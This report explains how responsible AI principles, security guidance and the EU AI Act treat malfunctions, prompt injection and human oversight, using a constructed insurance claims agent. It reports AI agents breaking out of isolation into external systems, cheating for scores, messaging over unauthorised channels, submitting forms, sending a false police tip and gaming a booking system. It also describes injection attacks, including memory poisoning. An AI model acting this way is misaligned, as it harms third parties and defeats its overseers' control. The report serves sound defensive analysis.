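# Responsible AI principles for malfunctions, prompt injection and human intervention in final decisions

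## What the principles ask for and where they come from

Responsible AI principles are short public statements about how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Governments, international bodies and companies publish them, and most cover many topics, including privacy, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. Three of their requirements concern control over a running system. The system should fail safely, so that when it malfunctions (departs from its specified or reasonably expected behaviour), it does little harm and people can stop it. It should resist prompt injection, an attack in which someone writes text so that an AI model treats it as an instruction, against the wishes of the user or the organisation running the system. And people should keep the final say over consequential decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such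 as decisions about loans, jobs, medical care or benefits.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) states that "AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". This principle is too general for an engineer to build from or an auditor to check a product against. Somebody first has to turn it into a requirement, a statement so specific that a system either meets it or does not. Engineers then build a design feature to meet the requirement. Finally, a test or an operating record provides evidence of whether the feature works in the conditions where people depend on it. The provider, which builds an AI system, and the deployer, which puts it to use, share this work.

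### What an agent consists of

Control matters most when a system takes actions as well as answering questions. An agent is an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses tools to carry out a task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that an agent differs from a chatbot by working in a loop, in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs an answer from a person.

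Anthropic divides an agent into four parts. The model supplies the knowledge and reasoning it learned in training. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails for the job. For an agent that files travel expenses, it might include a rule to flag anything over a hundred dollars. Tools are the services and programs the agent can call, such as email, a database or a payment system. Without them, the expenses agent could read a receipt but not submit it. The environment is the place where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach, so the data and the stakes differ between a company laptop and a private phone, even for the same agent.

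Anthropic observes that most policy debate centres on the model, but that even a well-trained model can be abused through careless instructions, an over-permissive tool or an exposed environment. The argument is sound, though it suits a vendor because it places part of the responsibility on customers. People with no agents to sell make it too. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies, illustrates it with several invented scenarios. In one, a company gives an agent the job of installing software patches and broad write access to every device. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The insider had no right to delete the logs, but the agent's permissions allowed it. A better model might have refused, but narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion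 whatever the model did.

Another scenario turns on a tool. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement, with wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool in the agent's workflow, acquires the agent's privileges along with it, and then alters contracts and approves payments. The audit log looks normal, because every action ran under a trusted identity. The agencies also describe an agent with the goal of maximum uptime that switches off security updates to avoid reboots, which is a fault in the instructions. Their standing remedy for faults of access is least privilege: an agent should have only the access that its present task needs. (The agencies draw the parts a little differently from Anthropic and count memory and external data sources separately; both fit under the environment.)

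All three demands therefore apply to all four parts. An organisation that has tested only its model has left the other three parts untested, and one of them may be the weakest.

### A constructed example: the claims assistant

The following case is constructed. No real insurer or product lies behind it, and the figures are round so that the arithmetic stays easy.

An insurer, the deployer, uses an agent to handle 10,000 claims a month over 160 working hours. The agent reads the documents that claimants upload, such as repair bills, receipts and photographs. It pays 6,400 of the claims itself, or 40 an hour. These payments average $300, with a limit of $500 each. The other 3,600 claims go to three human reviewers. These claims include every one the agent proposes to refuse, since it cannot refuse any itself.

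At this pace the insurer pays out about $12,000 every working hour, or $1.92 million a month, on claims that no person has looked at. Each reviewer receives 1,200 files a month, or seven to eight an hour, which leaves about eight minutes per file if the reviewers do nothing else all day.

In this example, the model reads the bills and assesses the claims. The instructions contain the $500 limit and the rule about refusals. The tools include the payment system, and the environment includes the folders where uploads arrive. Those uploads are untrusted content, which means any input that someone other than the user or the deployer could have written or altered. Nearly everything the assistant reads about a claim is untrusted content.

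If the insurer sets the $500 limit only in the model's instructions, a misreading or a planted line in a repair bill may be enough to get past it. If the payment system itself rejects any larger sum from the assistant, the limit holds whatever the model does. The six agencies recommend this second kind of constraint, which an agent cannot override.

### From principle to evidence

Under the OECD text, mechanisms should exist so that people can override a system that shows undesired behaviour. The insurer might turn this principle into a requirement that any reviewer on duty can halt all automatic payments within one minute. To meet it, the insurer could build a switch that withdraws the assistant's permission to use the payment system. To gather evidence that the switch works, the insurer would press it on an ordinary working day and check whether any payments still leave the account.

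Even this simple test can mislead. At 40 payments an hour, one leaves every 90 seconds on average. If payments come at random intervals, none would leave in the next minute about half the time, even if the switch did nothing. The insurer has to watch for perhaps a quarter of an hour, in which ten payments would normally go out, before the absence of payments is good evidence that the switch worked.

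For attacks, the requirement might be that no text in an uploaded document can change who receives a payment or how much. The evidence would come from uploading documents with planted instructions and counting how many succeed. For refusals, the insurer already has an approval gate, a point at which an action waits until an authorised person allows it. Its log will show several thousand decisions a month, each with a reviewer's name. This proves that the gate exists, but not that the reviewers would notice a wrong refusal in eight minutes.

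Evidence is currently the weakest of the steps. Anthropic concedes that no rigorous, standard way exists to compare how well agents resist prompt injection or how reliably they flag their own uncertainty. Companies test their own systems with their own methods, and no independent party verifies the results. The six agencies write that existing security evaluations for agents can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, and that the resulting gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". A deployer that asks its provider for proof is likely to receive figures it cannot compare with those of other providers.

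### Three documents compared

The OECD, an organisation of 38 member countries, adopted its Recommendation, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, on 22 May 2019. G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month later. The European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use the OECD definition of an AI system in their rules or guidance.

Much of the OECD text on failure dates from a revision in May 2024. In that revision, member governments added a clause stating that it should be possible to override, repair or decommission a system safely if it risks undue harm. They also extended the clause on human oversight to cover uses outside the intended purpose and misuse, intentional or not. The OECD's background note refers to override "by human interaction", but the override clause omits those words, so an automatic shutdown would also satisfy it. The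 human oversight clause, which falls under the rule of law and human rights, describes oversight as a "capacity" that should be appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art.

South Korea, an OECD member, has defined roles in more detail. Its government's *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (AI Ethics Principles of the Republic of Korea, 2026) replaces guidelines from 2020. The Korean business daily Money Today (2026) reports that the guidelines were revised because generative AI has become commonplace and agents and physical AI have appeared. The new text sets out three values (human dignity, the common good of society, and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles, of which human-centredness, safety and reliability bear on failure, attack and intervention. An annex assigns tasks under each principle to providers, to users, and to government and society. For instance, a user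 who finds an AI system working outside its permitted scope should stop relying on it and tell those responsible.

Under the Korean principles, those who develop or use AI *must* set a minimum performance standard and keep the system above it in its intended conditions, but they should *endeavour* to let people intervene where necessary. In the annex, the government explains the softer wording by saying that as AI takes on wider and more complex work, people can hardly supervise every process or take part in each judgement. Defining the system's role, monitoring it and intervening when needed therefore become options alongside direct involvement. Developers and users may check, restrict or halt the system's operation, depending on its purpose and its effect on people. On this reading, a deployer could follow the principle with good monitoring and a stop control, even if no person took part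 in any individual decision. The claims assistant, whose refusals all go to a reviewer, goes further than the Korean text requires. Under transparency, the annex adds that people seriously affected by a decision should receive enough explanation to object or request a fresh examination.

The government also declines to rank its principles. When two conflict, it says the parties concerned should look for a balance that fits the situation. This leaves the insurer to decide alone how many payments to delay in order to allow more checking.

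CISA (2026), the civilian cyber security agency of the United States, announced the six-agency guidance on 1 May 2026. The other agencies include the American National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is written for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and it lists measures for each stage of an agent's life, from design to daily operation. It turns what OECD governments call robustness into specific features. An agent should stop and pass the matter to a human reviewer in uncertain scenarios. It should keep some of its functions when others fail, which engineers call graceful degradation. Operators should be able to perform a rollback, a return to an earlier state known to be good.

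| | OECD (2019, revised 2024) | South Korean government (August 2026) | Australian Signals Directorate and partners (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Appropriate functioning in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions; mechanisms to override, repair or decommission | Minimum performance standard; continuous checks during use; prompt response so that damage does not spread | Fail-safe defaults; stop and escalate when uncertain; graceful degradation; rollback to known-good behaviour |
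| Attack | Security throughout the lifecycle; no mention of prompt injection | Preparation for misuse and external attack, in proportion to risk; safeguards that are hard to bypass; no mention of prompt injection | Prompt injection by name, including text from web searches and emails; input validation and filters; least privilege; a list of approved tools |
| Human intervention | Capacity for human agency and oversight, appropriate to the context | Effort to let people intervene where necessary; means to check, restrict or halt the system | Human approval before high-impact actions; designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary |
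| Legal force | None; a political commitment | None; a voluntary norm without penalties | None; general guidance, with a disclaimer of liability |

The texts differ most on attacks. The OECD and Korean texts mention that outsiders may attack an AI system, but not that the attack may consist of a sentence in an email. On intervention, the agencies add a rule that the other two lack and that is easy to overlook, which is that the agent must not decide whether its own action needs approval. The claims assistant follows this rule for refusals, because the insurer has fixed in advance that they all go to a reviewer. It follows the rule less clearly for the rest of the 3,600. If the model itself judges which claims look doubtful enough to refer, it is partly deciding when human approval is needed.

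The agencies' broadest advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. They tell operators to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they do not specify whether to rate each action separately or to rate repeated errors together. This is a gap in the guidance, since agents tend to do the same thing many times. An operator who rates the claims assistant's $300 payments one at a time will find it low-risk, but the same mistake in every payment over an eight-hour day would affect 320 payments worth $96,000, which may not count as low-risk.

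### How far anyone has to comply

None of the three documents is law. The OECD treats its recommendations as a political commitment and expects countries to do their best to follow them. The status of Korea's principles is more contested, because the government presented them as a common reference for all of society.

Ministers approved the principles on 24 August 2026, and they drew immediate criticism. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs the Center for AI, Data and Policy at Gachon University, called them a declaration of values in The Korea Times article *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*. He pointed out that nobody faces sanctions for ignoring them, and that ethical issues differ so much between services and industries that the effect will depend on concrete codes for each field. An industry official told the newspaper that companies already have to do most of what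 the principles ask, so they are a framework without much practical impact.

Others in the industry worried instead that the principles might work as regulation in disguise (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026). They cited the clause on disclosing protected material used in training, which a team leader at an AI company expected to influence the rules now under discussion. Both complaints can be true of different clauses. A competent firm already prepares for external attacks, so asking it to do so changes nothing, but disclosing its training material would change a good deal.

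The government replied that the principles are voluntary norms and do not replace legislation, and promised case-based guidance, checklists for individual sectors and teaching materials. Good checklists would meet the objection about detail but not the one about force, because they will be voluntary too. The government also says in the annex that nobody should read it as creating new duties. The AI Basic Act, the Korean statute under which the government issued the principles, does place legal duties on businesses that work with "high-impact" AI. It took effect in January 2026. An accompanying guideline, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, has a chapter on how to meet these duties, with sections on risk management, explanation, user protection, human supervision and documentation.

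The European Union has also put these demands into law, but the most relevant part does not apply yet. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The strictest duties, including human oversight and resilience to faults and attacks, concern "high-risk" systems. These include the stand-alone systems in the Act's Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to The National Law Review. They also include AI inside products that already fall under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. The duties were due to apply to the Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI inside those products from 2 August 2027. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according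 to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

Legislators said they delayed the rules because the burden of complying was heavier than expected. The technical standards that would tell providers how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies and procedures for checking compliance. In the terms used above, Europe had written its requirements before anyone had agreed on the features and the evidence.

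Other parts of the Act already apply. The first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, the rules for providers of general-purpose models in August 2025, and transparency duties in August 2026. Providers and deployers have also had a duty to train staff since February 2025. The Omnibus loosened that duty from ensuring that staff have sufficient AI literacy to taking measures that support its development. An insurer whose approval gate depends on three reviewers with eight minutes a file therefore faces a weaker training requirement for those reviewers.

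## What counts as a malfunction

The definition of a malfunction uses two standards, specified behaviour and reasonably expected behaviour. The specification is whatever the provider and the deployer wrote down, such as the claims assistant's $500 limit or the rule that it cannot refuse a claim. Reasonable expectation covers what nobody thought to write down. For example, paying the same bill twice is a malfunction even if the insurer never told the assistant not to do it.

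The specification of an AI system also has to include an acceptable error rate. In *How to deploy AI safely*, Zunger, Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer for AI, calls error an intrinsic part of how AI works, and he thinks a business that needs the right answer every time should probably not use AI for the job. Suppose the insurer tested its assistant before launch and accepted that 2 per cent of automatic payments would be wrong. That makes 128 wrong payments in an average month of 6,400. If the errors are independent, the count will fall between about 106 and 150 in 19 months out of 20. A month with 140 wrong payments is therefore consistent with the rate the insurer accepted, while a month with 250 means that something has changed. A deployer that never measured its error rate cannot tell whether a month's errors are normal.

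### Five explanations for one wrong payment

If the assistant pays $450 on a repair bill for $45, the cause could be a malfunction, an ordinary error within the accepted rate, an attack, misuse by a member of staff or a wrong setting. The payment record may look the same in every case, but the cause determines what has to be fixed and who has to fix it.

| Explanation | What happened | What needs repair | Who acts first |
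|---|---|---|---|
| Known error | The assistant misread a smudged bill, as it does at about the accepted rate | The payment | Claims staff |
| Malfunction | Since a model update, the assistant has misread the total on one common type of bill | The update, and every payment made since | The insurer, to stop payments; then the provider |
| Attack | A line planted in the bill told the model to pay ten times the total | The route from uploads to payments; other files from the same source | The insurer's security team |
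| Misuse | A clerk knowingly entered a friend's bill at ten times its value | The clerk's access | The insurer's managers |
| Wrong configuration | Staff who connected a garage's billing system put the decimal point in the wrong place | The setting, and every payment it affected | Whoever controls the setting |

A wrong diagnosis can be expensive. An insurer that mistakes an attack for a known error will write off $405 and leave the attacker free to try again. If it blames the model when the fault is a wrong setting, it may pay for a new model and keep overpaying the garage.

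The categories overlap. A wrong setting is not a malfunction of the model, but a claimant who deals only with the insurer's service as a whole could fairly call it a malfunction, so a report of a malfunction needs to name the part that failed. An attack can also leave a lasting fault. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes how the company's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, used one successful prompt injection to plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory. The agent then carried the instructions into later sessions. Closing the route of the attack does not remove the planted instructions, so someone also has to clean the agent's memory.

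Microsoft uses the broader term "failure mode", which includes attacks. It published the first version of its list, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, in April 2025. The team used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that examines how each part of a system can fail and what would follow. The list separated failures unique to agents, such as one agent impersonating another, from older failures that agents make worse.

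The 2026 revision draws on twelve months of attacks on working systems and adds seven categories:

- plug-ins or tool descriptions that carry hostile instructions;
- goals that an attacker redirects under cover of the task;
- agents that claim permissions they do not have when dealing with other agents;
- instructions hidden in what an agent sees on a screen;
- early content that biases an agent's later steps;
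- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools;
- disclosure of the agent's own internal design.

Nearly all of these require an attacker, as you would expect in a list made by people whose job is to attack systems. The additions will not help a deployer much with an outage or a slow decline in accuracy.

### The main kinds and their signals

An outage is the easiest malfunction to notice, because work stops. The insurer could set an alarm to go off whenever 15 minutes pass without a payment. At the claims assistant's usual pace, a gap that long would occur by chance only three or four times a year. The alarm shows that payments have stopped, but it doesn't identify the cause.

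Wrong output is harder to find when the system responds at its usual speed and in its usual format. Zunger recommends sending a random share of decisions to several reviewers, human or AI, and tracking how often they agree. Disagreement suggests that the criteria are unclear or the case is difficult. Agreement is less informative, because reviewers can make the same mistake, particularly if they are copies of the same model. The insurer would do better to have people work out the correct payment from the original documents without seeing the assistant's figure.

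It would also need a fairly large sample. If the insurer checks 200 payments a month, it should find four wrong ones at the accepted error rate of 2 per cent, and eight if the rate doubles. An alarm set at eight would catch the doubling in a given month only a little more than half the time, and would miss it two months in a row about one time in five.

A wrong action through a tool changes something outside the system. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several of them. One model was supposed to stop before the last step of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. On 18 July, a model in another test run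 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The department's system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September, a delay the department called unacceptable. A submitted form produces no error message, so detecting this kind of malfunction requires comparing what the agent sent with what its task required. For the claims assistant, this means matching outgoing bank payments against approved claims every day.

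An agent can also carry out each step competently but exceed its authorised scope. In the same set of cases, Claude accessed public data without paying the agency's fee. Useful signals include requests that other systems refused, connections to addresses outside an approved list and the use of credentials that nobody issued for the task. But these signals mostly concern single steps. Microsoft's red team often succeeded through small escalations, none of which looked clearly abnormal on its own. Detecting them required analysing the whole session, which most of the systems the team attacked could not do.

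Performance can also decline over time because the provider changes the model or because the claims change, for example if garages adopt a new bill format. The insurer can detect a change in the system by running the same set of test claims every month and comparing the scores. If the claims change, however, the score could stay level while the real error rate climbs, because the test set still contains the old bills. The insurer therefore also needs to test samples of recent claims.

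### Incidents, hazards and three hard cases

Regulators mostly ask about harm. According to the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), an AI incident is an actual harm and an AI hazard is a potential one. The full definition, which beSpacific, a law and technology site, reproduces, covers any event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. It lists four types:

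- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Since "use" is enough, an incident need not involve a malfunction.

The EU AI Act sets a higher threshold. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report such incidents. *How to report serious AI incidents*, the law firm OlarteMoure's summary of the European Commission's draft guidance, extends the term to systems that "may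 cause" these harms, but the Act's own wording excludes near misses.

The definitions give different results for a credit model that errs exactly as often as its documentation predicts. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 4 per cent of creditworthy applicants, as documented. By that figure it is working, but the average could consist of 2 per cent for four-fifths of these applicants and 12 per cent for the rest. Zunger describes how this might happen. A model expects the average length of an applicant's continuous employment but receives the average length of each job, so it badly misjudges consultants and others who string short contracts together. If the people in the worse-treated group share a sex or an ethnic origin, the refusals may amount to unlawful discrimination. If so, they would be an OECD incident and could be a serious incident under the Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission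 publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of what financial firms would have to report. Whether the model is also malfunctioning depends on what the lender specified, which is a good reason to write down an error rate for each group.

Whether a fluent but false answer counts as a malfunction depends on who offered the system and what they offered it as. A model's provider may have warned that some answers will be invented, in which case an invented answer is a known error of the model. But suppose a shop uses the model for customer service on its website, and it gives a customer the wrong refund deadline. Customers can reasonably expect a shop to know its own deadlines, so the shop's service has malfunctioned even if the provider's model has not. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view of Air Canada's responsibility for its chatbot.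 If the customer notices the error in time, it is at most a hazard. A missed refund might count as harm to property, but it would not be serious in the Act's sense.

The third case comes from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which comments on a news report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The agency calls such behaviour specification gaming, meaning that an agent achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. The user got the booking and perhaps never prohibited tampering with the list, but this is still a malfunction by the standard of reasonable expectation. The harm to the other customer was far too small for the EU definition. The agency advises users to review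 what their agents do, and businesses that run online services to look for weaknesses that agents might exploit.

### The unauthorised access during tests in 2026

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the behaviour to four patterns of misalignment, the company's term for conduct at odds with what the developers intended. The agents cheated to get a better score, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated through channels they had no permission to use, and adopted goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per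 cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board.

OpenAI also blames its own safeguards and procedures. It ran these tests without the protections that its customers' systems have. When it later measured the models' tendency to break into infrastructure, it found that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold. So both the model and the harness around it failed.

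The first response shows what can happen when a malfunction is only partly diagnosed. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents took down an internal software service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had restored their message board and internet access, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began a few days later. The security team had fixed the security fault but not the behaviour that exploited it. Another team had seen signs of that behaviour in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

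Anthropic then searched its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic judged the cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", which in this report's terms means that it attributed them mainly to a wrong configuration.

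On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew that judgement, writing that it had relied too much on what the models stated about their own beliefs. Its researchers had since rerun the models from points within the original records and changed the evidence they saw. This is a good way to separate the two explanations, because a model that attacks only out of a mistaken belief should stop once the mistake becomes plain. Claude Mythos 5 continued when the signs of a real network became clearer, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised attacking the company. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no single root cause in training. It still believes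 that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

Both explanations can be correct, and each calls for a different fix. A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), also supports the revised view. Because the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, a connection left open by mistake cannot explain the unauthorised actions it took. However, the models in all these tests ran without the cyber safeguards of the public versions, so the results are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

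The change of diagnosis does not affect whether these events were incidents. The OECD's public monitor had already labelled the Anthropic case an AI incident in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), on the ground that unauthorised access harms property. An AI system wrote the label, which is not an official OECD view. The European position is less clear. A&O Shearman note that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents leaves out general-purpose models with systemic risk because a different article of the Act governs reporting for them.

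## How systems are designed to fail safely

A system fails safely when a fault puts it into a safe state, where it does no further harm while people examine what went wrong. For the claims assistant, this could mean that payments stop while new claims wait in a queue. Zunger advises deployers to write down in advance what might go wrong, with a plan for each item. The plan may be to change the system, to let another part of the business absorb the failure, or to notice the failure in time and be able to respond.

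In the earlier example, a model update makes the assistant misread a common type of bill. The insurer first has to detect that payments are going wrong and contain the fault by stopping them. A fallback, which is a simpler or human process, handles the claims that cannot wait. To recover, the insurer restores the records and the earlier version of the model. It then owes the affected claimants an explanation and the right amount of money, and it has to fix the cause so that the next update does not bring the fault back. Early detection matters most because the wrong payments continue until a person or an automated check detects them.

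### How errors build up over a task

An agent that gets each of 50 independent steps right 99 per cent of the time will get all 50 right only about 61 per cent of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). At 69 steps, the figure drops below half. To complete 50 steps without error 95 per cent of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

This calculation assumes that one error does not affect the next step and that nobody repairs anything. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats it only as a baseline, since both assumptions often fail. In one experiment the paper describes, a model's accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of its earlier work. In the paper's illustrative example of how repair helps, each step has a 3 per cent chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5 per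 cent chance per step of becoming an irreversible failure. With no repair, about one run in ten avoids such a failure over 100 steps. If each step also has a 25 per cent chance of repairing an existing error, about six in ten do.

Halving the rate of new errors, without repairing any, would raise the figure only to about three in ten. The parameters are invented, so the exact numbers mean little, but the example shows why designers try to catch errors during a task as well as prevent them.

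### Checking outputs

An output check compares a model's output with a rule or a second source before the output takes effect. In the simplest checks, a program confirms that the amount is a number below $500 and that the bank account belongs to the claimant, but a payment can pass both tests and still be wrong. A stronger check works out the answer again, for instance by having a separate program read the total on the bill. Some deployers also use another model to judge things that no simple rule covers, such as whether the repair on the bill matches the damage in the photographs.

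Two checks give less protection than they seem to if they depend on the same evidence. Suppose each misses one wrong payment in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one in a hundred gets past both. But if both read the same blurred scan, the second might miss half of what the first missed, and five in a hundred get through. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often the second check fails on cases the first has missed. In a study they cite of AI monitors that approve payments, every reliable way of fooling the monitors relied on a source they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4 per cent.

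Detecting an error also does little good unless the system corrects it. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the faulty information. The agents often made a new plan but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the problem.

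Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs behind these figures, and no human checked a sample of its annotations. The runs come from collections published in 2025, so newer agents may do better. All of the runs are failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents catch their errors and succeed.

### Stopping the system

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that halts a system when a measured error signal passes a limit. In its normal state, it lets work through and counts errors. When the count passes the limit, it switches to a halted state and blocks further work, regardless of the model's output. After a set time, or once an engineer makes a repair, it enters a trial state and lets a few cases through. If these succeed, it returns to normal; otherwise, it halts again. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) includes the three-state breaker among twelve design patterns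 for agents, where it stops an agent from spending money on calls to a model provider whose service is failing.

The insurer can limit wrong payments with a check that halts the system after a set number of payments. At 40 automatic payments an hour, a fault that makes 20 per cent of them wrong produces eight wrong payments an hour. Over six hours, that is 48 wrong payments, worth $14,400 at the average of $300. If a check halts the system after 50 payments, the fault runs for 75 minutes and produces 10 wrong payments, worth $3,000. The loss may be smaller than these totals, since paying $300 on a claim worth $250 loses only $50.

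The breaker works only if the check detects the fault. Suppose a separate program compares the total on every bill with the payment, and the breaker halts the system if at least six in a batch of 50 don't match. If 20 per cent of payments were wrong, about 95 per cent of batches would trip the breaker. At the accepted error rate of 2 per cent, only about one batch in 2,000 would, which means a false alarm less than once a year. These figures assume that the program reads every bill correctly and that the fault makes the payment differ from the bill's total. If the assistant started paying for damage that the policy excludes, the totals would still match and the breaker would not trip.

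The trial state needs similar care, because ten correct payments in a row are weak evidence of a repair. A system that still gets 20 per cent wrong would also do this about one time in ten. If the trial has 20 payments and allows at most one error, a healthy assistant would pass 94 per cent of the time and the faulty one 7 per cent. Reviewers should check the trial payments before the money is sent.

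Limits on the rate and amount of payments protect against faults such as an agent stuck in a loop, but they would not stop this one, because the wrong payments are normal in number and size. A common way to limit the rate is a token bucket. Each payment uses a token, the bucket refills at a fixed pace, and the payment system refuses any payment when the bucket is empty. If the bucket holds 20 tokens and gains 50 an hour, a looping assistant can make at most 70 payments in its first hour. With the $500 limit on each payment, the insurer can lose at most $35,000 in that hour, even if it doesn't know what the fault is.

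Operators can also revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords or digital keys that identify it to other systems. They first cancel the key at the payment system, where the agent cannot restore it, and then end any open sessions, which may stay active after the key is cancelled. They next deal with requests already on their way to the bank, then look for other keys the agent could reach. Giving each agent its own short-lived key makes this faster and avoids cutting off other systems. Revocation contains a fault but does not fix it, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its agents regained internet access.

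Once payments have stopped, the fallback begins. The insurer's three reviewers already have a full workload and cannot absorb another 40 claims an hour. Stopping a service also does harm, so the plan has to specify which claims to review first. The fallback also needs a safe default. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter crashed the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of these runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The equivalent for the insurer would be to pay a standard amount whenever the model fails to respond. It would be better to pay nothing and put the claim in the queue.

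### Restoring what can be restored

A rollback starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the system's state at a known moment. The insurer would first copy the current state, so that investigators can still study the fault, and then restore the model version and the claims records from before the update. It would then have to compare the restored records with the bank's, because the rollback does not reverse payments already made. If the restored records list a paid claim as unpaid, the assistant will pay it again. In research that Wang and colleagues cite, rollbacks in existing agent software led to double payments.

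*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that correcting an agent's information does not undo what its actions changed, and that restoring its environment can leave its memory out of date. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working information and environment together, but keeps a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent does not repeat it.

Rollback can also restore the cause of the error. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have failed again. They did not rerun the agents to test this.

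Some actions cannot be rolled back. *POLAR* (2026) explains that in classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the original state. By this standard, the insurer can reverse a change to its own database but cannot reverse a bank payment on its own, because the claimant may already have spent the money. It can instead take a compensating action, such as requesting repayment, to offset the effects of the original action. In SagaLLM, a system that *POLAR* describes, a language model prepares a compensating action for each step when it sets up the task. If a step fails, the system carries out these actions in reverse order. Compensating actions can also fail, and some harms cannot be adequately compensated.

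| Action by the claims assistant | Can the insurer undo it? | Best control beforehand | Repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a claim's status in the insurer's records | Yes | Save the old value | Restore the old value |
| Put a payment in a queue for the bank | Yes, until the queue goes out | A waiting period | Delete the payment |
| Send money to a claimant | Only with the claimant's help | Limits, a circuit breaker and an independent check | Ask for repayment, or pay what is missing |
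| Email a claimant's documents to a stranger | No | A block, or an approval gate | Tell the claimant and ask the recipient to delete them |

It is often sensible to let an agent proceed with reversible actions, keep good records and correct mistakes later, but irreversible actions require money and effort to be spent on prevention. Designers can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible by delaying it. If the insurer held every payment for two hours, all 50 payments would still be in the queue when a breaker tripped after 75 minutes, and the breaker could cancel the ten wrong ones before any money left. Every claimant would wait two hours longer, which is probably trivial for a repair bill.

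Few agents support rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, calls rollback the "rarest capability" in these systems and finds that the ability to reverse outside effects, such as payments, is rarer still. Most of the surveyed systems do not record which actions followed from which piece of information, so their operators have no list of decisions to repair if the information turns out to be false.

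### Testing recovery after a lost confirmation

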